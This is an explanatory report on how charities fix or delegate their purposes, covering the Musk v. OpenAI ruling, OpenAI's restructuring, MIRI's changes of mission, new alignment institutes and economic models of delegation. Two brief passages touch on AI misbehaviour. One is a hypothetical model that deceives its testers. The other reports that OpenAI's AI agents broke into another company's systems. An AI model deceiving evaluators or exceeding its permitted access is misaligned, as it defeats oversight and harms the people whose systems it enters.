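On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide the merits of his claims. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure.

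The statute of limitations for the trust claim was three years. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued to the jury that this period had run out because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the caps on profit.

Gradual drift is generally hard to challenge in court, because a donor who sues at the first small change may have little harm to show but may miss the legal deadline by waiting until the change is unmistakable. A founder could reduce the problem by requiring the board to report any change of structure to a named outsider who has the right to sue. Each change would then have a clear date, and someone would have a duty to notice it.

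Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he had done so by early December 2026. The Miami Herald reported that Gonzalez Rogers warned an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Even a successful appeal on timing would leave the question of the trust for another trial.

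### Was the purpose kept, or was it too vague?

OpenAI's defenders can argue that it kept its purpose and changed how it pursued it. Every version of its stated purpose includes public benefit. Donations were never going to pay for AGI, and Microsoft's investment in 2023 alone was more than 250 times what Musk gave. Without that kind of money, OpenAI would probably have had little influence over the technology and far less than $130 billion for charity. This explains why all the leading founders, Musk included, were considering commercial arrangements by 2017, and why two attorneys general could accept a large for-profit company under a charity's control.

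It explains less well what OpenAI dropped. The directors may have had good reasons to stop releasing their research, but in 2016 OpenAI had called openness central to the mission, so it was more than a convenient method. OpenAI also kept describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" up to its tax filing for 2023, four years after it had started promising returns to investors. And if nonprofit control was a means of keeping AGI safe, the directors needed a strong reason to propose giving it up in 2024. They kept nonprofit control only after two attorneys general intervened, and they cited the same mission for both plans.

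A critic would say that the purpose was too vague to restrain anyone. That would explain how the directors could reverse their position on control within five months without changing a word of the mission. It would also explain how easily private interests could fit within the purpose. While the founders were arguing over structure in 2017, Brockman asked in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The note doesn't prove that money decided anything, but a purpose as general as OpenAI's makes it hard for an outsider to tell a good reason from a self-interested one.

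However, the purpose did restrain OpenAI in 2025. The attorneys general had power over the restructuring because OpenAI was a charity with a stated purpose. An ordinary company could have reorganised without asking either state, and would not have had to give a charity's committee the power to stop its products.

So the purpose had some force, but mainly when officials outside the board chose to use it. The founders put a weak promise about open source into the certificate but nothing about who should control AGI, which mattered most later. If they had written that the nonprofit must keep control of any AGI it helped to create, the directors would have had to amend the certificate before proposing otherwise, and the attorneys general would have had a definite rule to enforce.

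### How the foundation reads its purpose now

The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its three initial programmes are life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. It defines resilience as practical technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. When OpenAI restructured, it committed $25 billion to health and resilience but gave no timetable. In September 2026 the foundation announced projects on public health data, forecasts for small farmers and voice technology.

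The programmes reflect two interpretations of the mission. The work on medicine and farming takes powerful AI as given and tries to spread its uses. The work on resilience, like the safety committee, is partly about whether the technology will be safe enough to benefit anyone. The purpose covers both without ranking them, so the foundation could spend nearly everything on medicine and still comply with it. A ranking would matter a great deal to a founder who thought unsafe AGI could undo the medical gains.

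The foundation has moved closer to the 2015 certificate in one respect. The founders' specific purpose was "to provide funding" for AI research, development and distribution, which fits a grantmaker better than a laboratory.

The resilience programme will be the hardest to run independently. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board, which should help it judge technical work. But Not For Private Gain warns that the foundation may be biased against research that could reveal risks in OpenAI's own models. The foundation's wealth is largely in OpenAI shares, so a grant that led OpenAI to delay a model could reduce the money available for later grants.

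## Alignment nonprofits: MIRI and the institutes founded in 2026

OpenAI's directors kept a broad purpose and changed how they pursued it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older and much smaller nonprofit, reversed its original aim. Its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible, but it now campaigns for an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Unlike Carnegie's or Duke's foundations, MIRI has no large permanent endowment, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is still a leading figure there. It is therefore an example of a founder who changed his own mind and has to keep finding donors who agree with him.

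### From hastening AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after a predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence and transform the world. A 2001 announcement, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building an AI that could improve itself. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's current chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explains that the founders were in a hurry to build such an AI because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral.

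Yudkowsky then examined the problem carefully for the first time and concluded that he had been completely wrong, because a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have terrible goals. Around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now known as alignment.

According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission that the institute reported to the tax authorities stayed the same from 2000 to 2006. It was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Someone who expects every superintelligence to be kind could use those words, and so could someone who thinks that kindness has to be engineered. Yudkowsky was already publishing on how to design a Friendly AI by April 2001, so the change was probably more gradual than a single date suggests.

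Four more changes of focus followed:

| From about | New focus | Leader at the time | Mission in the tax filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI quickly | The three founders | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2003 | Making such an AI safe | Yudkowsky | No change |
| 2006 | Building a community of researchers and supporters | Tyler Emerson, then Michael Vassar | Reworded in 2007 and 2010 |
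| 2013 | Mathematical research | Luke Muehlhauser | Reworded in 2013 |
| 2017 | Alignment research with more engineering | Nate Soares | No sign of a change |
| 2023 | Policy and public communication | Soares, then Bourgon | Same opening sentence as in 2013 |

The institute began building a community because it was short of people. In 2003 Yudkowsky wanted to hire "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. The institute ran a yearly conference from 2006 to 2012, and in 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a website about reasoning well. In 2008 the institute also gave a grant to help found OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The institute soon lost interest, and the research director who led its work on the project stepped down in 2010.

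Muehlhauser ended much of the outreach. The institute sold the conference in December 2012, took its present name the next month, and announced in April 2013 that it would focus on mathematics. Most of this work, called agent foundations, was about how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Bourgon adds that MIRI wanted the young field of alignment to start well outside the institute too.

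In 2017, Soares and Yudkowsky moved most of MIRI's effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering, and the next year MIRI began keeping most of its results private by default. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

In 2023, MIRI decided to try to persuade governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon gives two reasons. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public was taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *Time*'s most-read page for a week, and the majority leader opened a Senate forum that Bourgon attended by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Even so, Bourgon wrote that policy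 work seemed "very unlikely to save us", though every other plan seemed even less likely to.

### What the mission allowed

MIRI is a Georgia corporation. The missions in its tax filings are good evidence of what its leaders thought they were doing. But like the missions in OpenAI's filings, they don't change the purpose clause in the articles of incorporation. It is unclear whether MIRI's board also amended the articles in 2007, 2010 or 2013.

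The 2013 wording has lasted longest. Its stated purpose is "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". For that purpose, according to the text reproduced in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, MIRI may do research, raise awareness, advise researchers, leaders and the public, and "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". The opening sentence still appears in MIRI's *Form 990 (2024)* (2025).

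Under Muehlhauser, MIRI thus added awareness and advice to its mission in the same year that it decided to do less outreach. A decade later, Bourgon could make them the main work without rewording the mission. The last of the four means is now awkward, since it lets MIRI build the kind of system it wants governments to prohibit. The conflict is fairly small, because Bourgon wants to delay superintelligence only until people know how to develop it safely. He wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never did.

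MIRI often described itself more narrowly than this in public. In January 2021 its homepage read "We do foundational mathematical research". By the end of 2024 it described its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI (MIRI 2024). A year later its stated goal was to help humanity make "smart and sober decisions" on the subject (MIRI 2025). If a donor had sued over the change, these statements could have mattered, as a hospital's did in the Queen of Angels case. The word "Research" in MIRI's name might also have counted against it, but its filings explicitly mentioned raising awareness, which would have been a strong answer.

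### Would a narrower charter have helped?

If the founders had written in 2000 that the institute's purpose was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, the charter would have committed the institute to what Yudkowsky soon came to see as a dangerous mistake. The directors could probably have amended it, but they might have had to keep using earlier donations for the old purpose. A narrow charter about safety would have been much better, but the founders couldn't have written one, because they didn't yet think safety was a separate problem.

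It is harder to judge whether MIRI should have adopted a charter in 2013 that limited it to mathematics. Such a charter would have hindered the change in 2023, so the answer depends on whether that change was wise. MIRI's leaders would say that the limit would have kept them on research they no longer expected to succeed in time.

At least one colleague disagreed, and Bourgon included the dissent in his post. The colleague argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should hire more people to run experiments and should work on technical questions that regulators need answered, such as how to measure safety. The colleague also expected more from persuading AI developers than from regulation in the next few years. A reader who commented on the post predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage others from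 doing technical work.

Both sides can cite what has happened since then. Several new institutes are pursuing theory again, partly because AI systems can now help with the mathematics, and one of them lists agent foundations among its interests. If MIRI had stayed with mathematics, it might be leading this work. But its leaders could reply that the same progress in AI has brought the danger closer, and that alignment theory has yet to change how anyone trains a frontier model. MIRI's broad mission still allows it to return to mathematics if the theorists turn out to be right, whereas a mathematics-only charter would have made it hard to move to other work.

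A narrow prohibition might have been more useful than a narrow purpose. The mission reported from 2007 began "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and the OpenCog grant fit that purpose. A clause against funding attempts to build AGI would have ruled out the grant and left MIRI free to make every later change.

MIRI's leaders now treat flexibility as a principle. Bourgon describes the organisation as people who care about humanity's future and share "a loose set of intuitions" about the challenges, and he doesn't want to commit it to more than that. If an old MIRI belief turns out to be wrong, he thinks MIRI should drop it. Carnegie similarly advised his Dunfermline trustees to discard freely. This flexibility also means that MIRI's donors can't be confident about what their money will support in five years.

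### MIRI's donors, and where it stands in late 2026

In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth $15.6 million. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of it a year through 2024 and could use the rest from 2025, according to Timelines. The terms limited how fast MIRI could spend the money, but apparently not what it could spend it on. By the end of 2023 MIRI could have spent at most $7.5 million, so more than half of the gift was still available when MIRI changed from a research organisation to mainly a campaigning one. The donor may have been happy with that, but a donor who wasn't could have prevented it by adding a sentence that restricted the gift to research.

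New money has been harder to find. MIRI took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. At the end of 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and said it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work. It hoped to raise $6 million, but received $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had agreed to match the first gifts.

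MIRI had expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. With the fundraiser's $3.4 million and no other income, it would have about $5.4 million left at the end of this year, or eight months' spending. It may well have received other gifts since.

MIRI's 2026 budget set aside $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on how governments could halt AI development. MIRI still supports a small amount of technical alignment work. This year it has started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and published a memo collecting Chinese officials' statements in favour of international cooperation (MIRI). Its proposed treaty is still a draft. In September, on the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that a congressman had held up a copy in the chambers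 of Congress in January.

An endowed board that changes direction can keep paying its staff even if all outsiders dislike the change. On these figures, MIRI could pay its staff for less than a year without donations, so its donors have close to a veto over such a change.

### The stated purposes of three new institutes

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent. It changed its name within weeks because co-founder Geoffrey Irving found that a friend had just started a company with the same name, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. His co-founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

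Resolution says it is "aiming at higher confidence via a portfolio of theory and empirics bets". By higher confidence it means having principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to think that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can control the situation. One such reason could be a proof that unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably rare if training goes on long enough. Irving and his colleagues don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to do so under simplifying assumptions and then bring training practice closer to those assumptions.

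They also plan to automate as much of the research as possible. They say their list of research areas is "not fixed" and will depend on the research directors they recruit, who will have considerable freedom over direction and hiring. Carnegie's trustees did something similar when they built an observatory around George Ellery Hale.

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. RESI aims to build "the foundations needed to make superintelligence safe by design". Its model is cryptography. Early codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined exactly what security meant and invented methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. The founders want to do the same for AI, with guarantees that people can analyse before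 they deploy a system.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that MAISI will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI's risks and prompting ways to address them. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, Tsimerman says that MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped" by anyone who solved the problem before it opened.

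| Institute | End | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Fixed: justified confidence in alignment before anyone trains a superintelligence | Partly fixed: theory, experiments and automation, in any research area |
| RESI | Fixed: safe superintelligence | Largely fixed: definitions and guarantees that come before deployment |
| MAISI | Broad: safe superintelligence | Largely fixed: mathematics |

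These are public descriptions, and the institutes' legal purpose clauses may be broader, as MIRI's reported mission was. But a court may also consider the name, so "Mathematical" is a risky word for an institute that may later want to do other work. "Resolution" is less risky because it is too vague to suggest a particular purpose.

The descriptions also differ in how well they allow for discouraging results. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that it will speed up progress towards higher-confidence alignment "or find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard", so research that fails in an informative way would still do part of the institute's job. Irving and his colleagues stayed out of the AI companies partly for this reason, writing that "We might need to yell". RESI also counts proofs of impossibility among its results, and says that success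 will require influencing policy. But if safety by design proved impossible and some form of constant monitoring worked better, RESI would have to interpret its description very loosely to take up that work.

### How a grant can narrow a charter

Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in July. The grant is the funder's largest for AI safety so far, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and is about 20 times MIRI's annual budget. The two sides went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

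The conditions are reasonable for an organisation that barely exists. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and may not find them, and a funder has no reason to pay for computers that nobody uses. The conditions do not specify which theory Resolution should pursue.

They do favour one way of working, though. Suppose the directors conclude in 2028 that nobody can align a superintelligence in time and that they should focus on warning governments, as MIRI did in 2023. Resolution's stated purpose arguably covers this, since it promised to look for obstacles and to be loud about them. But a warning campaign needs few mathematicians and very little computing, so Resolution could lose up to $52 million, almost a third of the grant, by acting on its own findings. The same would apply if the directors decided that a dozen people without a data centre would do better than eighty with one.

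The announcement doesn't specify how many hires or how much computing would be enough, so the pressure may be slight. A founder who wants trustees to have wide discretion should still read the conditions of the first large grant as carefully as the charter, because the grant affects which of the activities allowed by the charter the trustees can afford.

Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only funder initially, and Resolution hopes to eventually raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million. Resolution will therefore care what the funder thinks even when it spends the unconditional part of its money. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages grantees to consider spending more, including on computing and salaries. Staff may find that advice hard to turn down when it comes from their only funder.

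A funder doesn't have to use this influence. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million over two years.

### Money that depends on AI shares

Resolution expects the field to receive much more money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic shareholders. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has estimated that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That would equal four or five Gates Foundations.

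The figure is a projection that assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was due to do so on 19 November. The figure also covers giving to every cause. If alignment research received 1 per cent of it, that would be $400 million a year, or two and a half Resolution grants.

MIRI has already had donors whose wealth was volatile. It raised $2.5 million in its 2017 fundraiser, nearly a third of it in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Its 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120. MIRI's possible explanations for the drop included lower cryptocurrency prices and its new secrecy, which made its research harder for donors to judge.

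Unlike cryptocurrency, AI shares also bring the conflict of interest that the OpenAI Foundation already faces, because alignment research can affect their price. An institute might hold $500 million in shares of one AI company and discover that the company's newest model deceives its testers. If publishing the result lowered the share price by 2 per cent, the institute would lose $10 million. Even if its researchers published without hesitating, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether it had withheld other results. Stan makes a similar point about the whole field, calling independent scrutiny of AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient Giving already funds some of that scrutiny by supporting Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

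An institute can avoid the direct conflict of interest by selling donated shares at once, but it can't sell the shares that its future donors still hold. Selling also wouldn't help it get access to the newest models, which AI companies may refuse to share with outsiders. Resolution expects it may need to spend heavily on security before the companies agree to give it access.

Some of this dependence might be useful. AI companies will probably be worth most if AI becomes very powerful, which is also when alignment research may be most urgent. An institute that kept its shares would then have more money when it needed more, and less if AI proved disappointing and the problem could wait. The argument fails if a serious accident makes alignment urgent and destroys the companies' value at the same time.

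The value of the gifts could also vary widely. An institute that spends 5 per cent of a $500 million shareholding each year has a budget of $25 million. If the shares rose tenfold, and Beryl Buck's rose by more than that, the budget would be $250 million. If they fell by four-fifths, it would be $5 million, which is less than MIRI spends now.

The companies have given much less cash so far. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that Irving's team ran before leaving to start Resolution.

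Donors who own shares in AI companies may find it easier to support Resolution, RESI or MAISI than MIRI. A successful technical institute could make those companies' products safer to sell, whereas MIRI is asking governments to stop the companies from building the products that investors are funding.

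## What the cases show about fixing and delegating

The table below compares the founders' choices with what followed. Resolution, RESI and MAISI are too new to include.

| Founding document | Fixed | Free | Who could change the terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's codicil, 1789 | Loans to young craftsmen, their terms, a 200-year term | Choice of public works | Nobody named; in practice courts | Lending to craftsmen died out in Boston; both funds fell far short of his forecast |
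| Smithson's will, 1826 | A name, a city, "increase & diffusion of knowledge" | Everything else | Congress, for the institution's structure | Research, then museums that depend on public money; political pressure since 2025 |
| Carnegie Institution, 1902 | Research and kindred objects | Subjects, methods, staff | Two-thirds of the trustees, within limits | Productive departments, and nearly 22 years of running a eugenics office |
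| Carnegie's peace endowment, 1910 | Abolishing war | Means | Trustees, but only after war is abolished | Backed a war in 1917; now a think tank |
| Carnegie Corporation, 1911 | Knowledge and understanding, mainly among Americans | Causes and recipients | Trustees for causes, the legislature for the charter | Left library buildings within six years; many new programmes |
| Rosenwald Fund, 1917 and 1928 | A deadline for spending everything | Almost any charitable work | Trustees, for the programme | Closed about nine years early |
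| Duke's indenture, 1924 | Recipients, shares, region, investments | How recipients use the money | Trustees within limits, otherwise courts | The list survives; courts loosened the investment rule |
| Buck's will, 1973 | Marin County | Almost any charitable use there | A court | The restriction survived a lawsuit |
| MIRI, 2000 | Friendly AI, later a good outcome from smarter-than-human AI | Means | Directors | Reversed its original aim |
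| OpenAI's certificate, 2015 | Public benefit from AI, no private gain | Nearly everything else | Directors, under state supervision | Now controls a very large company |
| Buffett's plan, 2024 to 2026 | A date for transferring the shares | Use of the money | His three children, unanimously | No result yet |

Instructions about method aged worst. Franklin's loans, Duke's dollar a day for hospital beds and Duke's rule on investments all depended on prices or customs that changed. Instructions about recipients and places lasted much better, because a university or a county can take up new work without anyone changing the terms of the gift.

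Fixing a purpose restrained trustees less than a founder might expect. Carnegie's peace trustees defended both arbitration and a war as means to peace, and OpenAI's directors cited the same mission for two opposite plans. In both cases the goal was so distant that almost anything could count as a step towards it. When a purpose held against a board that wanted to escape it, someone outside the board, such as the judge in the Buck case, had the power to enforce it.

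Wide discretion led to some of the best decisions in the table and some of the worst. It let the Carnegie Corporation shift its funding from library buildings to training librarians. It also let the Carnegie Institution take on the eugenics office.

### How much eleven cases can prove

Eleven cases is a small sample, and three of them come from one man. The older documents have also had far longer to go wrong. Franklin's terms ran for 200 years, while OpenAI's certificate is eleven years old.

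The table also overrepresents survivors, because charities that collapse early rarely leave much of a record. This can reverse a comparison. Suppose founders write 100 broad charters and 100 narrow ones. Fifty of the broad ones collapse early, and 40 of the remaining 50 do excellent work. Ten of the narrow ones collapse early, and 54 of the remaining 90 do excellent work. A historian who studied only the survivors would find that 80 per cent of the broad charters succeeded and 60 per cent of the narrow ones, although the narrow charters produced more successes.

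Differences in wealth and talent also make the comparison less reliable. Carnegie could fill a board with people who already ran large institutions, and they might have done well under almost any charter.

Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these problems. Franklin gave Boston and Philadelphia the same instructions, and Boston's fund ended up more than twice as large, so the managers evidently mattered a great deal. Duke's trustees worked under a single document, and its list of recipients lasted while its investment rule did not. The founder's wealth and the trustees' ability can't explain that difference, so it's better evidence about drafting than any comparison between Duke and Franklin.

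### The economics of delegation

An economic theory helps to explain these patterns. A principal (the founder) has to rely on a better-informed agent (the trustees) who wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent for choosing well, and can only decide which choices to allow. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the problem to a 1977 paper by Bengt Holmström.

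Suppose the right yearly budget for the invented malaria institute's laboratory is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million. The trustees will learn the right figure, but the founder won't. The trustees are fond of laboratories, so they always want to spend b million dollars more than the founder would. If b = 0.2, for example, they want to spend $200,000 too much. The founder's loss is the square of the difference between the actual budget and the right one, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

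If the founder fixes the budget at the midpoint, $500,000, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the trustees are free to choose, they miss by b every time, and the loss is b². Full delegation therefore beats the fixed budget when b is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29.

The founder can do better than either by letting the trustees choose any budget up to a ceiling. Ball and Gao show that the best ceiling equals the founder's best guess of the right budget in the cases where the ceiling limits the trustees. Here that ceiling is 1 − b, because it limits them whenever the right budget is above 1 − 2b, and the average of the numbers from 1 − 2b to 1 is 1 − b.

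The loss has two parts. When the right budget is below 1 − 2b, the trustees overspend by b as before, and this happens with probability 1 − 2b. When it is higher, they spend 1 − b, which is anywhere from b too much to b too little. Those cases add (2/3)b³ to the average loss. The total is:

b² × (1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

This holds for b up to 0.5. Two examples show the effect:

| Trustees' bias | Fixed at the midpoint | Full delegation | Delegation with a ceiling |
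|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 (ceiling of $800,000) |
| b = 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 (ceiling of $600,000) |

With a bias of 0.4, full delegation does almost twice as badly as the fixed budget, but delegation with a ceiling still does slightly better than the fixed budget. This advantage disappears only when the bias reaches 0.5, because the best ceiling is then the midpoint and the trustees would always spend exactly that amount.

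A ceiling can help even if the founder doesn't place it perfectly. Further algebra shows that any ceiling above 1 − 2b is better than none, as long as it is low enough to sometimes constrain the trustees. If b is 0.2, that means any ceiling above $600,000. A ceiling of $500,000 gives the founder a loss of 0.056, which is worse than leaving the trustees entirely free.

The ceiling works because it limits trustees only in the direction they are likely to err. Rosenwald's deadline did much the same for trustees he expected to hoard money. Franklin restricted his managers in many ways, including the age and marital status of the people they could lend to, though there is no sign that he expected the managers to be biased about either.

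### When a range is the wrong limit

Holmström proved that allowing a continuous range of choices is best in the simple case, where all conditions are equally likely, losses are squared and the agent's bias is constant. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) relaxed those assumptions and showed that a range is still best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

Constant bias is the assumption most likely to fail. *Random Cap* (2026), a paper on delegation under uncertainty, calls it more economically restrictive than squared losses, which mainly make the algebra manageable. Trustees of a peace endowment, for example, may be nearly unbiased in peacetime but badly biased once their own country is at war.

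According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano studied a bias that changes steadily with conditions. They found in 1991 that a range is still best if the bias changes little, but that allowing only two choices is best if it changes a lot. Removing the middle options can help when trustees react too weakly to events. For example, the malaria institute's trustees might trim the laboratory's budget only slightly when the evidence calls for a large cut. If the founder allows only $200,000 or $800,000, they must decide whether a large cut is justified.

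Ball and Gao found another reason to remove the middle options. In their model, the agent doesn't start out well informed and has to make an effort to learn. An agent with no choice has little reason to make that effort, so giving him discretion can lead him to learn more as well as let him use what he knows. The best set of choices often leaves out the one an uninformed agent would pick, which makes staying uninformed less appealing. Under some conditions, the principal even does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because she loses less by leaving that choice out.

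This may help explain why the Carnegie Corporation commissioned a study of its libraries. If the trustees had been required to keep building libraries whatever the study found, they would have had less reason to pay for it.

A living founder can also keep the decision and ask the trustees for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that handing over control is better than this as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the founder's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the founder worse off unless the conflict is extreme, perhaps because trustees who expect a veto propose whatever will pass. Buffett's giving in instalments probably served more as a way to stop funding in an emergency than as the routine veto Dessein warns against.

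### Adding time

The laboratory example involves a single decision, but a charter may govern thousands of decisions over a century. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) studies what happens to a fixed rule when circumstances change. It uses the word "drift" for a change in a law's effects while the law itself stays the same, which is nearly the opposite of the problem that worries founders.

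Their model has a legislature, an agency and two periods. Between the periods, a random shock shifts the effect of every policy up or down by the same amount. If the legislature has fixed the policy, everyone suffers the shock. If it has delegated the choice, the agency can offset the shock, but it will aim for the result it prefers.

Callander and Krehbiel found that requiring a supermajority to change the law makes delegation more attractive. Legislators who could never agree on a new policy may still agree to delegate, because fluctuations in a policy's effects hurt them all. But they often delegate less than would be best for the group, since a winning coalition can gain at the others' expense when circumstances change. For a charity, this suggests that a high threshold for amending the purpose does less harm if trustees already have wide discretion over means.

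The same reasoning can cover many years. Suppose the founder knows the right laboratory budget on the first day and fixes it exactly. After that, the right budget moves up or down at random, with variance v each year, and is no longer confined to the range from nothing to $1 million. After t years, the expected loss from the fixed budget is v × t. Free trustees keep up with conditions but start with a bias of b. Their aims also shift at random, with variance d each year, as members leave and opinions change, so their expected loss is b² + d × t.

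Delegation has the smaller loss once b² + d × t is less than v × t. If v is greater than d, that happens after this many years:

t = b² ÷ (v − d)

If v is less than or equal to d, it never happens, because the trustees' aims change at least as fast as the conditions they are supposed to follow.

The following numbers are invented. In both fields b is 0.2 and d is 0.002, so the trustees' aims typically move by about $45,000 a year. In the fast field v is 0.01, so the right budget typically moves by $100,000 a year. In the slow field v is 0.0025, so it typically moves by $50,000 a year.

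| Years since founding | Fixed budget, fast field | Fixed budget, slow field | Delegation, either field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Delegation catches up with the fixed budget after 5 years in the fast field and 80 in the slow one. If the slow field's variance were 0.001, below the trustees' 0.002, delegation would never catch up. The trustees' initial bias has a large effect because the formula squares it. With a bias of 0.4, they would need 20 years to catch up in the fast field and 320 in the slow one.

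These are the dates at which delegation starts to do better each year. Making up for the losses of the early years takes twice as long, so the totals are equal after 10 years in the fast field and 160 in the slow one. A founder who trusted these numbers would do best to fix the budget until delegation starts to do better each year, then let the trustees decide. Mill's time limit on a founder's directions works in much the same way.

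A founder can also try to reduce d, as Duke did by having his indenture read every year, or limit how long trustees' aims can drift, as Buffett did by setting a deadline.

### When nobody knows the odds

The calculations so far need probabilities, which a founder in a new field may not have. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss when a principal knows the agent's bias but has no idea which conditions are likely.

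In the laboratory example, the loss under free trustees is never more than b². A budget fixed at the midpoint can be off by half a million dollars, for a loss of 0.25. He and colleagues showed that, among rules that don't involve chance, full delegation is best for any b up to 0.5 and the midpoint is best above that. When every budget was equally likely, full delegation did worse than the midpoint once b passed 0.29. A founder who wants protection against the worst case should therefore tolerate considerably more bias before preferring a fixed rule than one who thinks every budget is equally likely.

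The ceiling of 1 − b is still a good choice. Its worst loss is also b², because the trustees' budget is always within b of the right one, in either direction. The founder therefore gets the same protection as under full delegation, and a smaller average loss if all budgets are in fact equally likely.

He and colleagues found that a rule involving chance can do better still. It always allows one low default, forbids the choices just above it, and sometimes allows a higher range whose limits are random. Trustees leave the default only when conditions justify a large move. For b = 0.5, their formula reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to about 0.17, but for b = 0.2 the loss only falls from 0.040 to 0.039, so a founder with reasonably loyal trustees gains almost nothing by writing a lottery into the charter.

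Founders may know even less about what future trustees will want. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) considers a principal who knows which choice the agent likes best in each situation, but not how he ranks the others when a rule takes that choice away. Its example is a long-lasting institution whose agents come and go. The paper finds that the best rules are then simple and leave no gaps in the permitted range, because a complicated rule gives the agent more ways to manipulate it.

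In one of their examples, the founder and the trustees agree on some decisions and disagree on others. If they agree on enough decisions, the founder should impose no limits at all, because limits on the others may lead the trustees to distort decisions they would otherwise have made well. For instance, trustees who face a cap on laboratory spending might start favouring field projects that produce samples for the laboratory.

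This conflicts with the advice to remove the middle, which assumes the founder can predict how trustees will react. That assumption is reasonable for a board the founder has just chosen, but much less so for its successors fifty years later.

### What the model leaves out

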